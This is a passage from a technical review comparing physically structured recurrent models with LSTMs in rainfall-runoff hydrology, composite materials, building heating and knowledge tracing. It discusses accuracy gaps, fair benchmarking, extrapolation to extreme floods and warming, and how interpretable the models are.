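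This evidence covers only the soil store. In the catchment that Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined, the LSTM bypassed the sound model's baseflow store, so a store can lose its meaning even when another in the same model keeps it. Agreement between the hybrid and conventional soil stores doesn't show that the conventional model is right, but it lets hydrologists apply what they know about the conventional store, including its faults, to the hybrid version.

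Lees and colleagues' probe was slightly more accurate, but it needs examples of the quantity it is meant to find. The hybrid's soil store is more convenient because it can be read even where no such examples exist, though there would then be no way to check it.

Named quantities also make mistakes easier to find. The researchers could see that PECAN was discarding snow because it has a loss term in millimetres, which they could plot month by month and compare with the snowpack. An ordinary LSTM has no such term, so if it had mishandled the same snow, they would have seen only that the June flow was too low and would have had to search 64 unlabelled cell states for the reason.

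## Measuring the accuracy cost where data are plentiful

A structured cell with sensible parameters may still predict worse than an LSTM. Its accuracy cost is the difference between its score and that of a well-trained LSTM with the same inputs, measured on data not used to train either model. For the best recent river models, the difference is 0.01 to 0.02 NSE. A flaw in the comparison can create, hide or reverse a difference that small.

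Differences of a few hundredths in NSE are easier to judge when converted to errors. On British rivers, the LSTM in Xia's study has a median NSE of 0.869, and CaRT, the model with eleven parameters, has 0.845. At those scores, the squared errors equal 13.1% and 15.5% of the variance in the river's flow. CaRT's squared error is therefore 18% larger than the LSTM's, and its typical error (the square root) is about 9% larger.

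### What a fair comparison needs

Both models need the same inputs, because even the one-day timing error in the older US rainfall data has a large effect. Xia found that switching between the old and corrected versions after training lowers the median NSE by about 0.2, which is ten times the differences between the models compared here.

Giving every model the same inputs can also limit the LSTM's accuracy. Hoedt and colleagues gave their networks rain, solar radiation, vapour pressure and the day's lowest and highest temperatures. Xia gave every model only rain, mean temperature and potential evaporation, because the conceptual models use nothing else. An LSTM can take extra variables without redesign. Equal inputs are right for measuring the accuracy lost to the structure, but they don't show how well the LSTM could forecast with all the available variables.

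The LSTM should also be trained on many catchments at once. A structured cell has stores and outflows built in, whereas an LSTM has to learn everything from examples, and one river supplies few examples of rare events. A 20-year record contains about one flood of the size expected once in 20 years. Six hundred such records contain about 600, although neighbouring rivers often flood together. Kratzert and colleagues recommend training on many catchments in a 2024 opinion paper, *Never train a long short-term memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*. A structured cell that matches an LSTM trained on one catchment may still be much less accurate than an LSTM trained on hundreds.

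This limits what we can conclude from the comparison by Wang and Gupta, who trained small LSTMs and networks of mass-conserving stores separately on each of 513 US catchments. The best network of each kind reached the same median skill score, 0.90, and the conserving ones needed fewer parameters (69 on average, against 116). A selection rule that could pick either kind chose an LSTM in 312 or 350 catchments, depending on the criterion. So when all the data come from a single river, conserving water seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all. But each LSTM was trained without data from the other 512 catchments. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling*, which also trains its models one catchment at a time, acknowledges that this approach loses information that catchments share.

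A single training run is not enough either, because each run starts from different random numbers. One of the LSTMs in Xia's US tests scored 0.751, 0.772 and 0.752 from three random starts, and the final structured model scored 0.760, 0.768 and 0.765. With one run of each, the LSTM could have come out anywhere from 0.012 ahead to 0.017 behind.

Researchers often average the predictions of several networks to improve accuracy. Suppose the measured flow is 11 mm and two networks predict 8 and 12 mm. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, or 5 on average. The average prediction is 10 mm, with a squared error of 1. The improvement of 4 equals the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean, so models that disagree more gain more from averaging. Comparing the average of several LSTMs with a single structured cell therefore exaggerates how much accuracy the structured cell loses, but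 comparing only single models leaves out an improvement that LSTM users can easily get.

The models should also be compared catchment by catchment. Suppose one model scores 0.50, 0.76 and 0.80 on three rivers and another scores 0.51, 0.72 and 0.81. The first has the higher median, 0.76 against 0.72, but scores slightly lower on two of the three rivers, so the median paired difference is −0.01. On 64 British catchments that Xia left out of training, the structured model similarly had the higher median, 0.755 against the LSTM's 0.723, but the median paired difference was −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

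Finally, the test needs years and catchments that played no part in any decision, including the choice of a cell's structure or an LSTM's settings. If we choose whichever version scores best in the test years, its score will be partly due to luck. Testing on new years shows whether a model has learned how the river behaves or only fitted its past record. Since a network can also use a catchment's attributes as labels for the rivers it trained on, we need new catchments to check whether it has learned a real link between attributes and behaviour.

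### How the gap narrowed

In 2019, Kratzert and colleagues found that LSTMs were much more accurate than conventional river models on hundreds of US catchments. Hoedt and colleagues followed the same set-up in 2021 on 447 catchments. Their LSTM had a median NSE of 0.763, compared with 0.676 for the best conventional model, a version of HBV, and 0.603 for SAC-SMA, another widely used model. Research groups experienced with each conventional model had fitted it, so careless tuning probably does not explain the gap. Part of the LSTM's lead came from averaging ten networks. In Xia's US tests, averaging three raised the NSE by 0.027.

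The conventional models also did badly when fitted to the whole region at once. The river model mHM scored 0.527 this way, compared with 0.666 when fitted to each catchment separately. VIC scored 0.307, compared with 0.551. Joint training helps an LSTM, but for these models there was no good way to turn a catchment's attributes into parameters.

Two designs then came much closer. The mass-conserving LSTM, which also averaged ten networks, scored 0.744, within 0.02 of the ordinary LSTM. By Xia's account, Feng and colleagues (2022) also came within 0.02, using a differentiable version of the river model HBV. In a differentiable model, a program can calculate how each parameter affects the error, so a neural network that supplies the parameters can be trained through the model.

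However, Feng and colleagues ran sixteen copies of HBV, each with its own parameters, and averaged their flows. Xia attributes most of the gain to this mixture, and says letting the network change some parameters daily added only 0.018. Poudel and Steinschneider's experiment with constant parameters is consistent with this, with a median of 0.71 for sixteen copies and 0.63 for one.

Averaging copies helps because the average behaves in a way that no single copy does. For example, if two draining stores each start with 100 mm, one with k = 2 days and the other with k = 50 days, their average outflow is 26 mm on the first day and 0.68 mm on the twentieth. A single store that starts with 100 mm and also releases 26 mm on the first day releases only 0.09 mm on the twentieth. The pair can produce both a sharp flood and a long dry-weather flow, but the catchment no longer has a single drainage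 time.

### Does conserving water cause the loss?

One explanation for the LSTM's higher accuracy is that it can compensate for rain and snow missing from the records, whereas a cell that strictly conserves water can't. If so, the conventional models could have the right equations and still be less accurate because they enforce a strict water balance.

Frame and colleagues examined this in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023) and in related work. According to Xia, relaxing the mass balance accounts for only a small part of the gap between the ordinary LSTM and conventional models. The scores reported by Hoedt and colleagues support that. Their conserving LSTM scores 0.019 lower than the ordinary one, and the best conventional model scores 0.087 lower. Conservation can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the gap, assuming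 it lowers a conventional model's score no more than it lowers the LSTM's.

Hoedt and colleagues also switched off conservation in separate parts of their network, using five randomly chosen catchments and nine runs of each version. Accuracy fell every time, and it fell most when water could appear or vanish while moving between cells. This seems to be only weak evidence in favour of conservation, because five catchments are few and the rest of the network had been designed around the constraint. The relaxed network that can exchange water with its surroundings is a better test of the rainfall argument, and it was still less accurate than the ordinary LSTM.

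Xia's final model conserves water almost to the limit of computer arithmetic and still matches the accuracy of single LSTMs. But it can rescale measured snowfall, draw in water from outside the catchment, and lose water across the catchment boundary or through the river bed. Conserving water this closely is evidently compatible with high accuracy when a model can correct its inputs and adjust how much water it exchanges with its surroundings. That accuracy does not establish whether the corrected amounts are real.

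### Three laws for a catchment model

In 1986 the hydrologist J. C. I. Dooge asked whether whole catchments have laws of their own. Xia proposes three such laws, which restrict the form a model can take but don't predict flow.

Under the law of conservation, the amount of water in a store can change only through flows between stores or across the boundary. Any correction to the model must therefore change a flow, rather than add 2 mm directly to the prediction. Under the law of dissipation, water moves from higher to lower potential (roughly, downhill or from high to low pressure), which fixes the direction of every flow. This law also limits evaporation and melt to the energy and water available.

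The law of aggregation concerns the use of a few stores to represent varied land. Suppose the outflow from a patch of soil grows with the fifth power of its water content. Two equal patches holding 120 and 80 mm then release 41% more water in total than two holding 100 mm each, because (1.2⁵ + 0.8⁵)/2 = 1.41. A model that tracks only the average has a value of 100 mm in both cases and can't distinguish them. How unevenly the water is spread depends on earlier rain and drying, so the missing detail acts as a memory of past weather, which a modeller can represent with an extra state.

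Under these laws, the modeller can improve a model only by splitting a store, adding a connection, changing the formula for a flow, or letting a coefficient depend on the weather or on a state that holds no water. Where possible, the change should have a setting that switches it off, so that the old model is a special case of the new one.

The laws don't determine how steeply outflow rises with storage or which processes matter in a given place. Xia takes formulas for these from decades of earlier hydrology and treats them as hypotheses to test against data.

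### The refinement loop

One of the errors that Xia and the AI agents found in CaRT followed the seasons. In rain-fed US catchments, the model predicted too little flow in spring and too much in autumn. This is what one would expect if the model let plants draw water before they had come into leaf and stopped them too early in the autumn. The remedy was to multiply potential evaporation by

1 − κ(1 − v)

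where v is the activity of the vegetation, between 0 and 1, and follows air temperature with a delay. With κ = 0.4 and v = 0.25 in early spring, the demand for water is 70% of its full value. Setting κ to 0 restores the old model.

Xia trained each candidate from several random starts on one set of years and compared it with its predecessor on later years. For the US, the training data covered 1980 to 1995 and the comparison data 1995 to 2010. Xia kept a change if it improved the model overall, or if it helped some types of catchment without harming the overall result. The final model, CaRT+, includes sixteen refinements and has 14 states and 35 parameters per catchment.

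The final comparison used separate test years, 2011 to 2019. Xia broke this separation once, by adopting the snow store for British catchments after seeing results from the test years and only then confirming it on the development years. Few British catchments have much snow, so this probably had little effect on the median.

### CaRT+ against two LSTMs

Xia trained every model jointly on 1989–2008, from three random starts, and used 2009–2010 to decide when to stop training. Xia left one in ten catchments out of both steps. Both LSTMs have 256 units. The first runs continuously through the weather record, and Xia tuned its settings. The second is the entity-aware LSTM (EA-LSTM) from Kratzert and colleagues (2019), whose input gate depends only on the catchment's fixed attributes and so stays constant in time. Xia kept nearly all of its published settings.

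The median NSE of single models in catchments with training data was:

| Model | Britain (602 catchments) | US (593) | Australia (505) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRT+ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 |
| EA-LSTM | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.753 |
| CaRT | 0.845 | 0.723 | 0.750 |
| Differentiable HBV, sixteen copies | 0.832 | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| HBV, one copy | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.707 |

The differentiable HBV is Xia's own version of the model by Feng and colleagues. It calculates snow from the catchment's average temperature, whereas CaRT+ divides each catchment into five elevation bands. This difference may explain part of HBV's deficit in mountains.

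The median paired differences, catchment by catchment, are smaller than the table suggests:

| CaRT+ compared with | Britain | US | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, single models | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.009 |
| EA-LSTM, single models | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.014 |
| LSTM, three runs averaged | −0.011 | −0.012 | −0.010 |
| EA-LSTM, three runs averaged | −0.003 | −0.008 | +0.001 |

With a single run of each model, CaRT+ is essentially no less accurate than the LSTMs by this measure. With three runs averaged, the LSTMs are ahead by 0.003 to 0.012 in Britain and the US, because averaging does little for CaRT+, whose three runs give nearly the same predictions. CaRT+ gains 0.002 in Britain and 0.006 in the US, compared with 0.009 and 0.027 for the LSTM. The LSTM runs disagree mostly on days of high flow, and averaging cancels some of those errors. This is a real advantage for anyone able to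 train three LSTMs, which is most people.

The agents had made it possible to try many ideas for CaRT+ quickly on British and US rivers, so some of the gains there might have been accidental. Australia provides a check because Xia added its catchments only after fixing the structure, and changed nothing except a lower limit that prevents a numerical failure in very dry places. The refinements still raised the median paired score over CaRT by 0.020, between the gains of 0.015 in Britain and 0.031 in the US. All the models used their US training settings, so the LSTMs weren't tuned for Australia either.

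NSE gives most weight to floods, and the results are less favourable at low flow. When Xia scored the logarithm of flow, which gives dry periods more weight, the single LSTM scored higher by 0.013 in Britain and 0.017 in the US. CaRT+ also overestimated the volume of low flow in US rivers by 30%, compared with 17% for the LSTM and 45% for the EA-LSTM.

The models have similar medians but fail in different places. In the US, the LSTMs did better in Texas and the northern Great Plains, and CaRT+ did better in the upper Midwest and the east. On Flat Creek, all three LSTM runs scored 0.30 or less and all three CaRT+ runs scored at least 0.66. The LSTM's largest advantage in Britain is on the Wye at Hedsor, an English chalk stream where the flow predicted by CaRT+ rises too far in late winter.

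### What the refinements contribute

To find out which additions mattered, Xia removed them one group at a time and retrained the rest. The gains below are medians of the paired differences in NSE.

| Group | What it adds | Parameters per catchment | Gain, Britain | Gain, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runoff generation | A surface layer, a wet zone by the stream, hollows that fill and spill, uneven soils | 11 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
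| Quick release | Hillslopes that connect to the channel when wet, sharper floods, effects of cold and frost | 8 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Evaporation | Seasonal plant activity, uptake from groundwater | 2 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Outside exchange | Inflow from beyond the boundary, losses through the river bed | 2 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Snow | Melt that depends on potential evaporation as well as temperature | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
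| All five | | 24 | 0.015 | 0.031 |

In the US, about half of the gain disappears without the evaporation group, which has only two parameters per catchment (plus three constants shared by all catchments). The eight parameters for quick release add almost nothing there, although they contribute the most in Britain.

The separate gains add up to 0.011 in Britain and 0.021 in the US, well short of the totals. When one group is missing, the others can partly compensate for it, so each separate gain measures only what the other groups can't replace.

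A group with a median gain of zero can still help in some catchments. Costa Beck, a spring-fed English stream, carries more water than falls on its catchment, and CaRT+ scores 0.33 there with outside exchange and −4.2 without it. The same group lowered the test score in humid US catchments by 0.0025, but Xia rightly kept it, having based the decision on the development years.

### Catchments left out of training

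CaRT+ does less well in new catchments. It matched the LSTMs on the 64 British ones, but on 68 US catchments its median was 0.674, against 0.719 for the LSTM and 0.722 for the EA-LSTM. In paired comparisons, it trailed the LSTM by only 0.003 and the EA-LSTM by 0.031. On 56 Australian catchments, it trailed the LSTM by 0.037, and its median was 0.614, below the much simpler CaRT's 0.664.

One cause is that CaRT+ conserves water even when its parameters are wrong. If they don't account for water lost before the gauge, the model has to send the surplus to the river. In the nine US catchments where CaRT+ scored below zero, typically only 10% of the precipitation reached the gauge during the training years, compared with 18% in the training catchments with the most similar attributes. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, where water disappears into limestone, CaRT+ predicted 2.7 times the measured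 volume, and the LSTM predicted 1.5 times.

The second cause is that CaRT+ must use one set of parameters. Suppose the attributes fit two kinds of catchment equally well, one with a flood of 10 mm today and the other with the same flood tomorrow. A model that predicts one of these floods has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, so 100 on average. A model that predicts 5 mm on both days always has a total squared error of 50. An LSTM can learn to predict this average because it outputs the flow directly.

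Xia tested this explanation by adding random noise to each catchment's attributes, running CaRT+ 32 times and averaging the flows. At one noise level, the median for catchments left out of training rose from 0.674 to 0.704 in the US and from 0.614 to 0.708 in Australia. It fell from 0.765 to 0.748 in the US catchments with training data, where flow records had already constrained the parameters. These figures suggest how much hedging could help, but Xia compared the noise levels on the left-out catchments themselves. For real predictions, Xia proposes choosing the level within the training set. Like the sixteen HBV copies, this method has the drawback of giving each catchment several values for its soil capacity, in this case 32.

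### Where the 35 values come from

The network that sets the 35 parameters takes 21 attributes of each catchment as input in Britain and 27 in the US and Australia. It has about 41,000 weights, compared with about 300,000 for an LSTM layer with 256 units and these inputs, as calculated from the LSTM equations. CaRT+ therefore still depends on a sizeable neural network, though not in its daily update.

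Xia says the parameters still need checking against independent estimates, for instance of soil water capacity. The paper leaves to later work whether different parameter sets fit equally well, and it doesn't claim that the parameters are identifiable.

The three runs agree closely on flow, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because different parameters can produce the same flow. The runs also weren't fully independent, since all three started from the same 35 values in every catchment and differed only in the hidden weights of the attribute network and the training noise. A proper test would start runs from widely different soil capacities and drainage times and check whether they converge on the same values.

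The constants shared by all catchments show why this matters. The temperature at which vegetation becomes active started at 8 °C and finished between 7.7 and 8.4 °C on all three continents. Plants might become active at similar temperatures on all three, or the data might constrain the value so weakly that training hardly changed it. The delay in the plants' response started at 20 days and changed to about 5 days in Britain, 14 in the US and between 114 and 147 in Australia. The runs agree fairly well within each continent, so the value is reproducible, but the 25-fold difference between Britain and Australia makes it doubtful that the constant measures the same thing in both places.

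The removal experiment also suggests that flow data can hardly determine the eight quick-release parameters in a typical US catchment, since a US model predicts almost equally well without them. Their values may still be identifiable in some rivers.

Even a parameter's permitted range can be chosen to keep training stable rather than for hydrological reasons. In CaRT+, Xia kept the fraction of a hillslope that is permanently connected to the channel at 0.5 or above because training became unstable when lower values were allowed. We could therefore infer little about the hillslope from a fitted value of 0.52.

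### Is the matched model still readable?

One objection to CaRT+ is that anyone can match an LSTM by adding enough parts, and the result may be just as hard to follow. The draining store has one parameter, CaRT has eleven, and CaRT+ has 35, which is too many for a hydrologist to predict in their head what happens when one of them changes.

The quick-release formula is a good place to judge this. The fraction of the hillslope connected to the channel is

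A = A_min + (1 − A_min) σ([θ − θ_c + λs + λ_W(W/W_ss − 1)]/s_θ)

where θ is the wetness of the hillslope, s the relative water content of the soil, W the groundwater and W_ss its usual level. The other symbols are constants. Suppose A_min is 0.75, θ_c is 0.57, s_θ is 0.06 and λ is 0.05. With the soil half full and groundwater at its usual level, the connected fraction is 0.77 when θ is 0.4 and 0.98 when θ is 0.7. This fraction then multiplies the outflow of the quick store, which also depends on the store's content and on temperature.

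Like an LSTM's gate, the formula is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of states, but it has three named inputs, while a gate in the LSTM has nearly 300, most of them unnamed. The weights λ and λ_W can't be negative, so wetter soil and higher groundwater can only increase the connected part of the hillslope. A reader can also set A_min to 1 to see what the model does without the mechanism.

CaRT+ remains much easier to inspect part by part than an LSTM. The whole model is harder to understand than its parts, because hillslope wetness, soil water and groundwater can each produce the same change in the connected fraction.

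There is also evidence that river flow data support fewer states, since two were nearly enough when Wang and Gupta modelled catchments individually. Two states that could influence each other's flows gave a median skill score of 0.87, compared with 0.85 for up to five states that couldn't. Those scores aren't comparable with Xia's, and five of the 14 states in CaRT+ are the same snow store at different heights. Wang and Gupta also warn that after their snow and soil units were trained together on river flow, the units no longer necessarily represented snow and soil, so a small model can be hard to interpret too.

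CaRT may be the better choice for someone who wants to interpret the parameters, although its NSE is about 0.02 lower than a single LSTM's in Britain and the US. CaRT with only the evaporation group added may also be a good compromise. It would have 13 parameters per catchment, and that group accounts for the largest gain in the US. However, removing the group from the full model doesn't show how much it would add to CaRT alone, so the smaller model would need its own test.

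## Scarce data, changed conditions and other fields

The LSTMs that matched or beat structured river models were trained on decades of records from hundreds of catchments and mostly tested on weather similar to that in training. With less data or under different conditions, a structured cell can be more accurate than an LSTM.

### Two sources of error

A model's error on new data has two sources, apart from noise that no model could predict. The first is the form of the model. If a real store drains faster than in proportion to its content, a cell with an outflow of S/k is wrong for every value of k, and a longer record won't correct it. The second is fitting from limited data. Training adjusts the parameters to accidents in a short record, such as one badly measured storm. This error shrinks as the record grows, and for simple models it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters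 divided by the number of observations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a structured cell trained on N examples has an error of 0.04 + 2/N and an LSTM has an error of 40/N. The 0.04 comes from the cell's form, and the LSTM is flexible enough to have no such error.

| Training examples | Structured cell | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.400 |
| 950 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.004 |

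The errors are equal when 0.04 = 38/N, so the structured cell is more accurate below N = 950 and the LSTM above it. If a better equation reduced the error from the cell's form to 0.01, the errors would be equal at 3,800 examples.

In practice, N is hard to count. Because large floods are rare, a record that is long enough for an LSTM to learn ordinary flow can be far too short for it to learn floods. The 0.04 also applies only to conditions like those in the test.

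A modeller can usually tell the two sources of error apart by training on increasing amounts of data. If the training error is low and the test error is high, the model needs more data or less freedom. If both level off at a similar, high value, the model's form is probably wrong. Oddo's PhyGRU had the right form but little data, and it beat every GRU after training on a single 60-second run of a simulated spring.

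### Metals and composites

Training data are slow to generate in the simulation of composite materials. To predict how a part made of stiff fibres in a softer matrix will deform, engineers can simulate the fibres and matrix in detail at every point of the part. This takes so long that they would like to replace the detailed simulation with a network, but the network's training data have to come from that same simulation.

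The network needs a memory because the stress in a material depends on its history. Take a metal with a stiffness of 200,000 megapascals that yields at 200 megapascals, which it reaches at a strain (relative stretch) of 0.1%. If we stretch it to 0.3%, the stress stays at 200 and the metal keeps a permanent, or plastic, strain of 0.2%. If we then release it to 0.25%, the stress is

stiffness × (strain − plastic strain) = 200,000 × (0.0025 − 0.002) = 100 megapascals

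On the way up, the stress at 0.25% was 200. The plastic strain is the state that separates the two cases.

Maia, Rocha and colleagues (2022), in *Physically recurrent neural networks for path-dependent heterogeneous materials*, put this law inside a recurrent cell. A layer of learned weights converts the strain on the composite into strains at a few "fictitious material points". Each point applies the same fixed matrix law and constants as the detailed simulation, and stores its own plastic strain and similar quantities as its state. A second layer of weights, all positive, combines the stresses at these points into the stress on the composite, and these weights represent how much each point contributes.

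The cell predicted unloading and reloading correctly without having seen either in training, because the material law built into it already covers them. A GRU, the model it was compared with, has to learn from examples what happens when the load comes off.

However, the fictitious points don't correspond to places in the real material. Training uses only the overall stress, so the points can follow any strains that together produce the right overall stress. In *On architectural choices for interpretability and thermodynamic consistency*, Maia, Meyer and colleagues (2026) later tested how restricting the final weights affects accuracy and interpretability. They trained networks on one to five loading curves and tested them on 150 others.

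The least restricted version lets every stress component at every point influence every component of the result. With 2 to 6 points, it needed about four curves to reach an error of 10%. The most restricted version gives each point a single weight and makes the weights sum to one, like shares of volume. Its error was 13% with just one curve but stayed near 12% as more were added, while the other versions fell below 5%. Its training error also levelled off, at about 10%, so the form of the network was limiting its accuracy. The invented example has the same crossover, but here the break-even point is only two or three curves.

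Another version reached an error below 10% with a single curve. It derives the final weights from the first layer:

point strain = E_j × overall strain

overall stress = sum over all points of w_j × E_jᵀ × point stress

E_j is the table of learned weights for point j, E_jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and w_j is a positive number. For one point with E = 2, w = 0.5 and a stress of 100, the overall stress is 0.5 × 2 × 100 = 100. If the overall strain rises by 0.001, the work done on the composite is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The strain at the point rises by 0.002, so the work done there, multiplied by its weight, is 0.5 × 100 × 0.002 = 0.1. These two amounts are always equal, so the network can't create energy out of nothing. The extra constraint improved accuracy because it holds for the real material, whereas the single-weight rule is only an approximation in a network with so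 few points.

The figure of one curve slightly understates the data used, since the researchers used another 150 curves to decide when to stop training. All the networks contained the material law, so their errors can be used to compare different kinds of structure with each other, but not with an LSTM.

The most accurate version wasn't the easiest to interpret. Maia, Meyer and colleagues compared the stresses at the fictitious points with those in the matrix of the detailed simulation. The energy-conserving version matched them poorly. The version that matched best connects only corresponding stress components and makes the weights sum to one. Its errors were as low as 10% for the average stress and below 20% for the maximum. Plastic strains matched much less well in every version. So a state can have the correct unit, satisfy the correct physical law and contribute to an accurate prediction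 without describing anything in the material.

Engineers care about the highest hydrostatic stress (the part of the stress that acts equally in all directions) because researchers have linked it to failure. Networks not trained on it were wrong by about 24% on average. When Maia and colleagues included it in the training error, networks with ten points and five curves reached errors of 7–10% on both this stress and the overall stress.

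### Floods larger than any in the record

People usually argue that built-in structure helps under changed conditions because its equations still hold outside the range of the training data. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, tested this on floods in 531 US catchments. They trained their models only on years in which the river stayed below its five-year flood, the flow it exceeds about once every five years, and tested them on years in which it rose above that level. This gave 9,489 years for training and 3,429 for testing. They left a one-year gap between training and test periods so that the LSTM's 365-day input couldn't overlap the two.

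Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for an average-sized ensemble of five LSTM networks, 0.71 for a hybrid of sixteen HBV copies whose parameters come from an LSTM, and 0.64 for a single HBV fitted to each catchment.

Errors for the flood peaks themselves are given as percentages of the observed flow. The LSTM was slightly better than the hybrid for peaks up to the 25-year flood. For rarer floods, the two were about equal, differing less than random starts of the same model did. Errors for the rarest floods were close to 60%, so neither model predicted them well.

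The hybrid did have one clear advantage. An LSTM's prediction usually comes from a final weighted sum,

predicted flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_n h_n

and every output h lies between −1 and 1. The prediction can therefore never exceed b plus the sizes of all the weights added together. With a constant of 5 and weights of 30 and −20, for example, the ceiling is 55, whatever the rainfall. In the flood experiment the ceiling was 83.9 mm a day, and the highest flow the LSTM ever predicted was 78.9 mm. Some of the observed floods exceeded 200 mm. In a wet part of the Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better on the rarest floods, seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors had floods above the ceiling.

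Leaving large floods out of training lowered the highest flow the LSTM could predict, so the limit would be less of a problem in normal use, when those floods are included. It would still matter to someone designing a dam for a flood larger than any on record. HBV's stores have no such limit.

But the hybrid also underestimated the largest floods because of its structure. HBV sends all water through a store before it reaches the river, which smooths out the peak. In dry central regions, where intense storms can run straight off the surface, the standalone LSTM did better. The LSTM inside the hybrid could adjust one parameter daily to let more water through, but in intense storms this parameter reached the limit of its permitted range. On two Oregon rivers, more water flowed past the river gauge during a flood than the rain gauges had recorded. The rain gauges may have missed some rain, or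 melting snow may have added water. A model that conserves water can't reproduce such a flood unless its stores already hold enough.

The experiment therefore doesn't support a general claim that structured models extrapolate better. They avoid the LSTM's ceiling, but they can still fail if the equation is wrong for extreme conditions.

### A warmer climate

Nobody can yet check predictions for a much warmer climate against measurements, so Wi and Steinschneider (2024) tested whether models respond to warming in a physically reasonable way (*On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*). They trained models on 141 catchments around the Great Lakes, then raised every temperature by 4 °C and left the rain unchanged.

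The test compares two ways of calculating potential evaporation. One uses temperature and day length. The other is based on the energy budget and also uses sunlight. The two agree closely for the past, when warm days were usually sunny. With 4 °C of warming and no extra sunlight, the temperature-based estimate is about 16% higher. Hydrologists generally consider the energy-based estimate more realistic. A model that has learned how evaporation works should therefore predict a smaller loss of river flow with the energy-based values than with the temperature-based ones.

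Three conventional models behaved this way, predicting a median loss of flow of 17–25% with the temperature-based values and 6–9% with the energy-based ones. The LSTM predicted a loss of about 20% in both cases. It had evidently learned to link low flow to high temperature instead of to potential evaporation, although it received both as inputs.

Conserving water didn't solve the problem. A mass-conserving LSTM was also fairly insensitive to the choice of formula, because it can discard any amount of water through its trash cell. Wi and Steinschneider then added a limit:

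predicted flow = outflow of the other cells + max(0, trash cell outflow − potential evaporation)

If the trash cell releases 6 mm on a day when only 4 mm could evaporate, the remaining 2 mm goes to the river. With this limit, the network's losses were much smaller for the energy-based values and close to those of the conventional models in both cases.

The limit had little effect on accuracy. On 71 catchments left out of training, tested on years after the training period, the median NSE was 0.68 for the LSTM, 0.65 for the mass-conserving network and 0.66 with the limit. The conventional models scored 0.47–0.50, partly because they had to use parameters from a nearby catchment.

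The limit also made the trash cell easier to interpret. Wi and Steinschneider compared its outflow with satellite-based estimates of actual evaporation, using the Kling–Gupta efficiency, on which 1 is perfect. The original network scored 0.53–0.57, and the limited one did about as well as the two best conventional models, which scored around 0.8. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the satellite estimates and the networks use the same energy-based formula for potential evaporation. The limit would be wrong where water leaves a catchment underground or through a canal.

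More varied training data helped only partly. In *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2022) found that an LSTM trained on 15 catchments could predict misleading increases in annual runoff under strong warming, while one trained on more than 500 responded more realistically. But in the 2024 test, an LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the US still predicted about 25% less flow around the Great Lakes.

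The reason seems to be that warm places are also sunny. Among pairs of US catchments with similar rainfall, one that is 4 °C warmer has, on average, about 20% less flow, 20% more potential evaporation and 9% more sunlight. Warming a catchment by 4 °C without adding sunlight raises its potential evaporation by only 9–14%. The LSTM treats a warmed catchment in Michigan as if it had moved south. Training on more catchments of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because temperature and sunlight would still rise together.

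The test also has limits. Raising temperature alone creates combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, which makes prediction difficult for any network. A real change in climate would alter other inputs too. The conventional models are also an imperfect standard, since they disagreed on whether low flows would rise or fall.

### Rooms that must warm up when heated

Correlated inputs cause a similar problem in buildings. Heating runs hardest in cold weather, so a flexible network trained on ordinary records may learn to associate more heating with colder rooms. A controller that relied on such a network could make bad decisions even if the network's predictions were usually accurate.

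The physically consistent neural networks that Di Natale and colleagues proposed in 2022 prevent this by fixing part of the update. For one room, with neighbouring rooms left out, that part is

E(t+1) = E(t) + a u(t) − b (T(t) − T_out(t))

where u is the heating power, T the room temperature and T_out the temperature outside. The constants a and b must be positive. An ordinary neural network runs alongside and handles other influences such as sunshine, and the predicted temperature is the sum of the two parts. The constant b has the same role as 1/k in the draining store. If b is 0.02 per hour and the room is 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, it loses 0.4 degrees in an hour.

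More heating can then never lower the predicted temperature, even in conditions absent from the training data. In the case study, the constrained network was about as accurate as ordinary neural networks on held-out data, and more accurate than a conventional thermal model. Later versions cover buildings with several connected zones. The guarantee covers the direction of the response but not its size, so b could still be too small if the neural network had learned to supply some of the heat loss.

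### What a student knows

In knowledge tracing, which predicts whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly, much of an LSTM's advantage can depend on one process missing from the structured model.

In the standard structured model, Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student either knows a skill or doesn't. The model has four parameters for each skill: the chance that the student knows it at the start, the chance of learning it at each exercise, the chance of guessing correctly without knowing it, and the chance of answering incorrectly despite knowing it. The model's state is the probability that the student knows the skill.

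Suppose this probability is 0.5, the guess rate is 0.2, the slip rate is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After a correct answer, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

The chance of learning raises the estimate to 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.84. The predicted chance of another correct answer is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.79. As long as students who know a skill answer correctly more often than those who guess, a correct answer can only raise the estimate.

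In 2015 Piech and colleagues reported that an LSTM far outperformed this model. On Assistments, a set of school mathematics exercises, the LSTM scored 0.86 and the structured model scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 50 skills, the LSTM had about 250,000 parameters and the structured model had 200.

Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, looked for the source of this lead. When they scored the structured model the same way as the LSTM, it reached 0.73, which removed almost a third of the difference. They then added a fifth parameter, the chance of forgetting. The original model assumes that a student never loses a skill, so it can only treat later mistakes as slips or as signs that the student never had the skill. With forgetting, the score rose to 0.83, which removed a further half, roughly, of the original difference.

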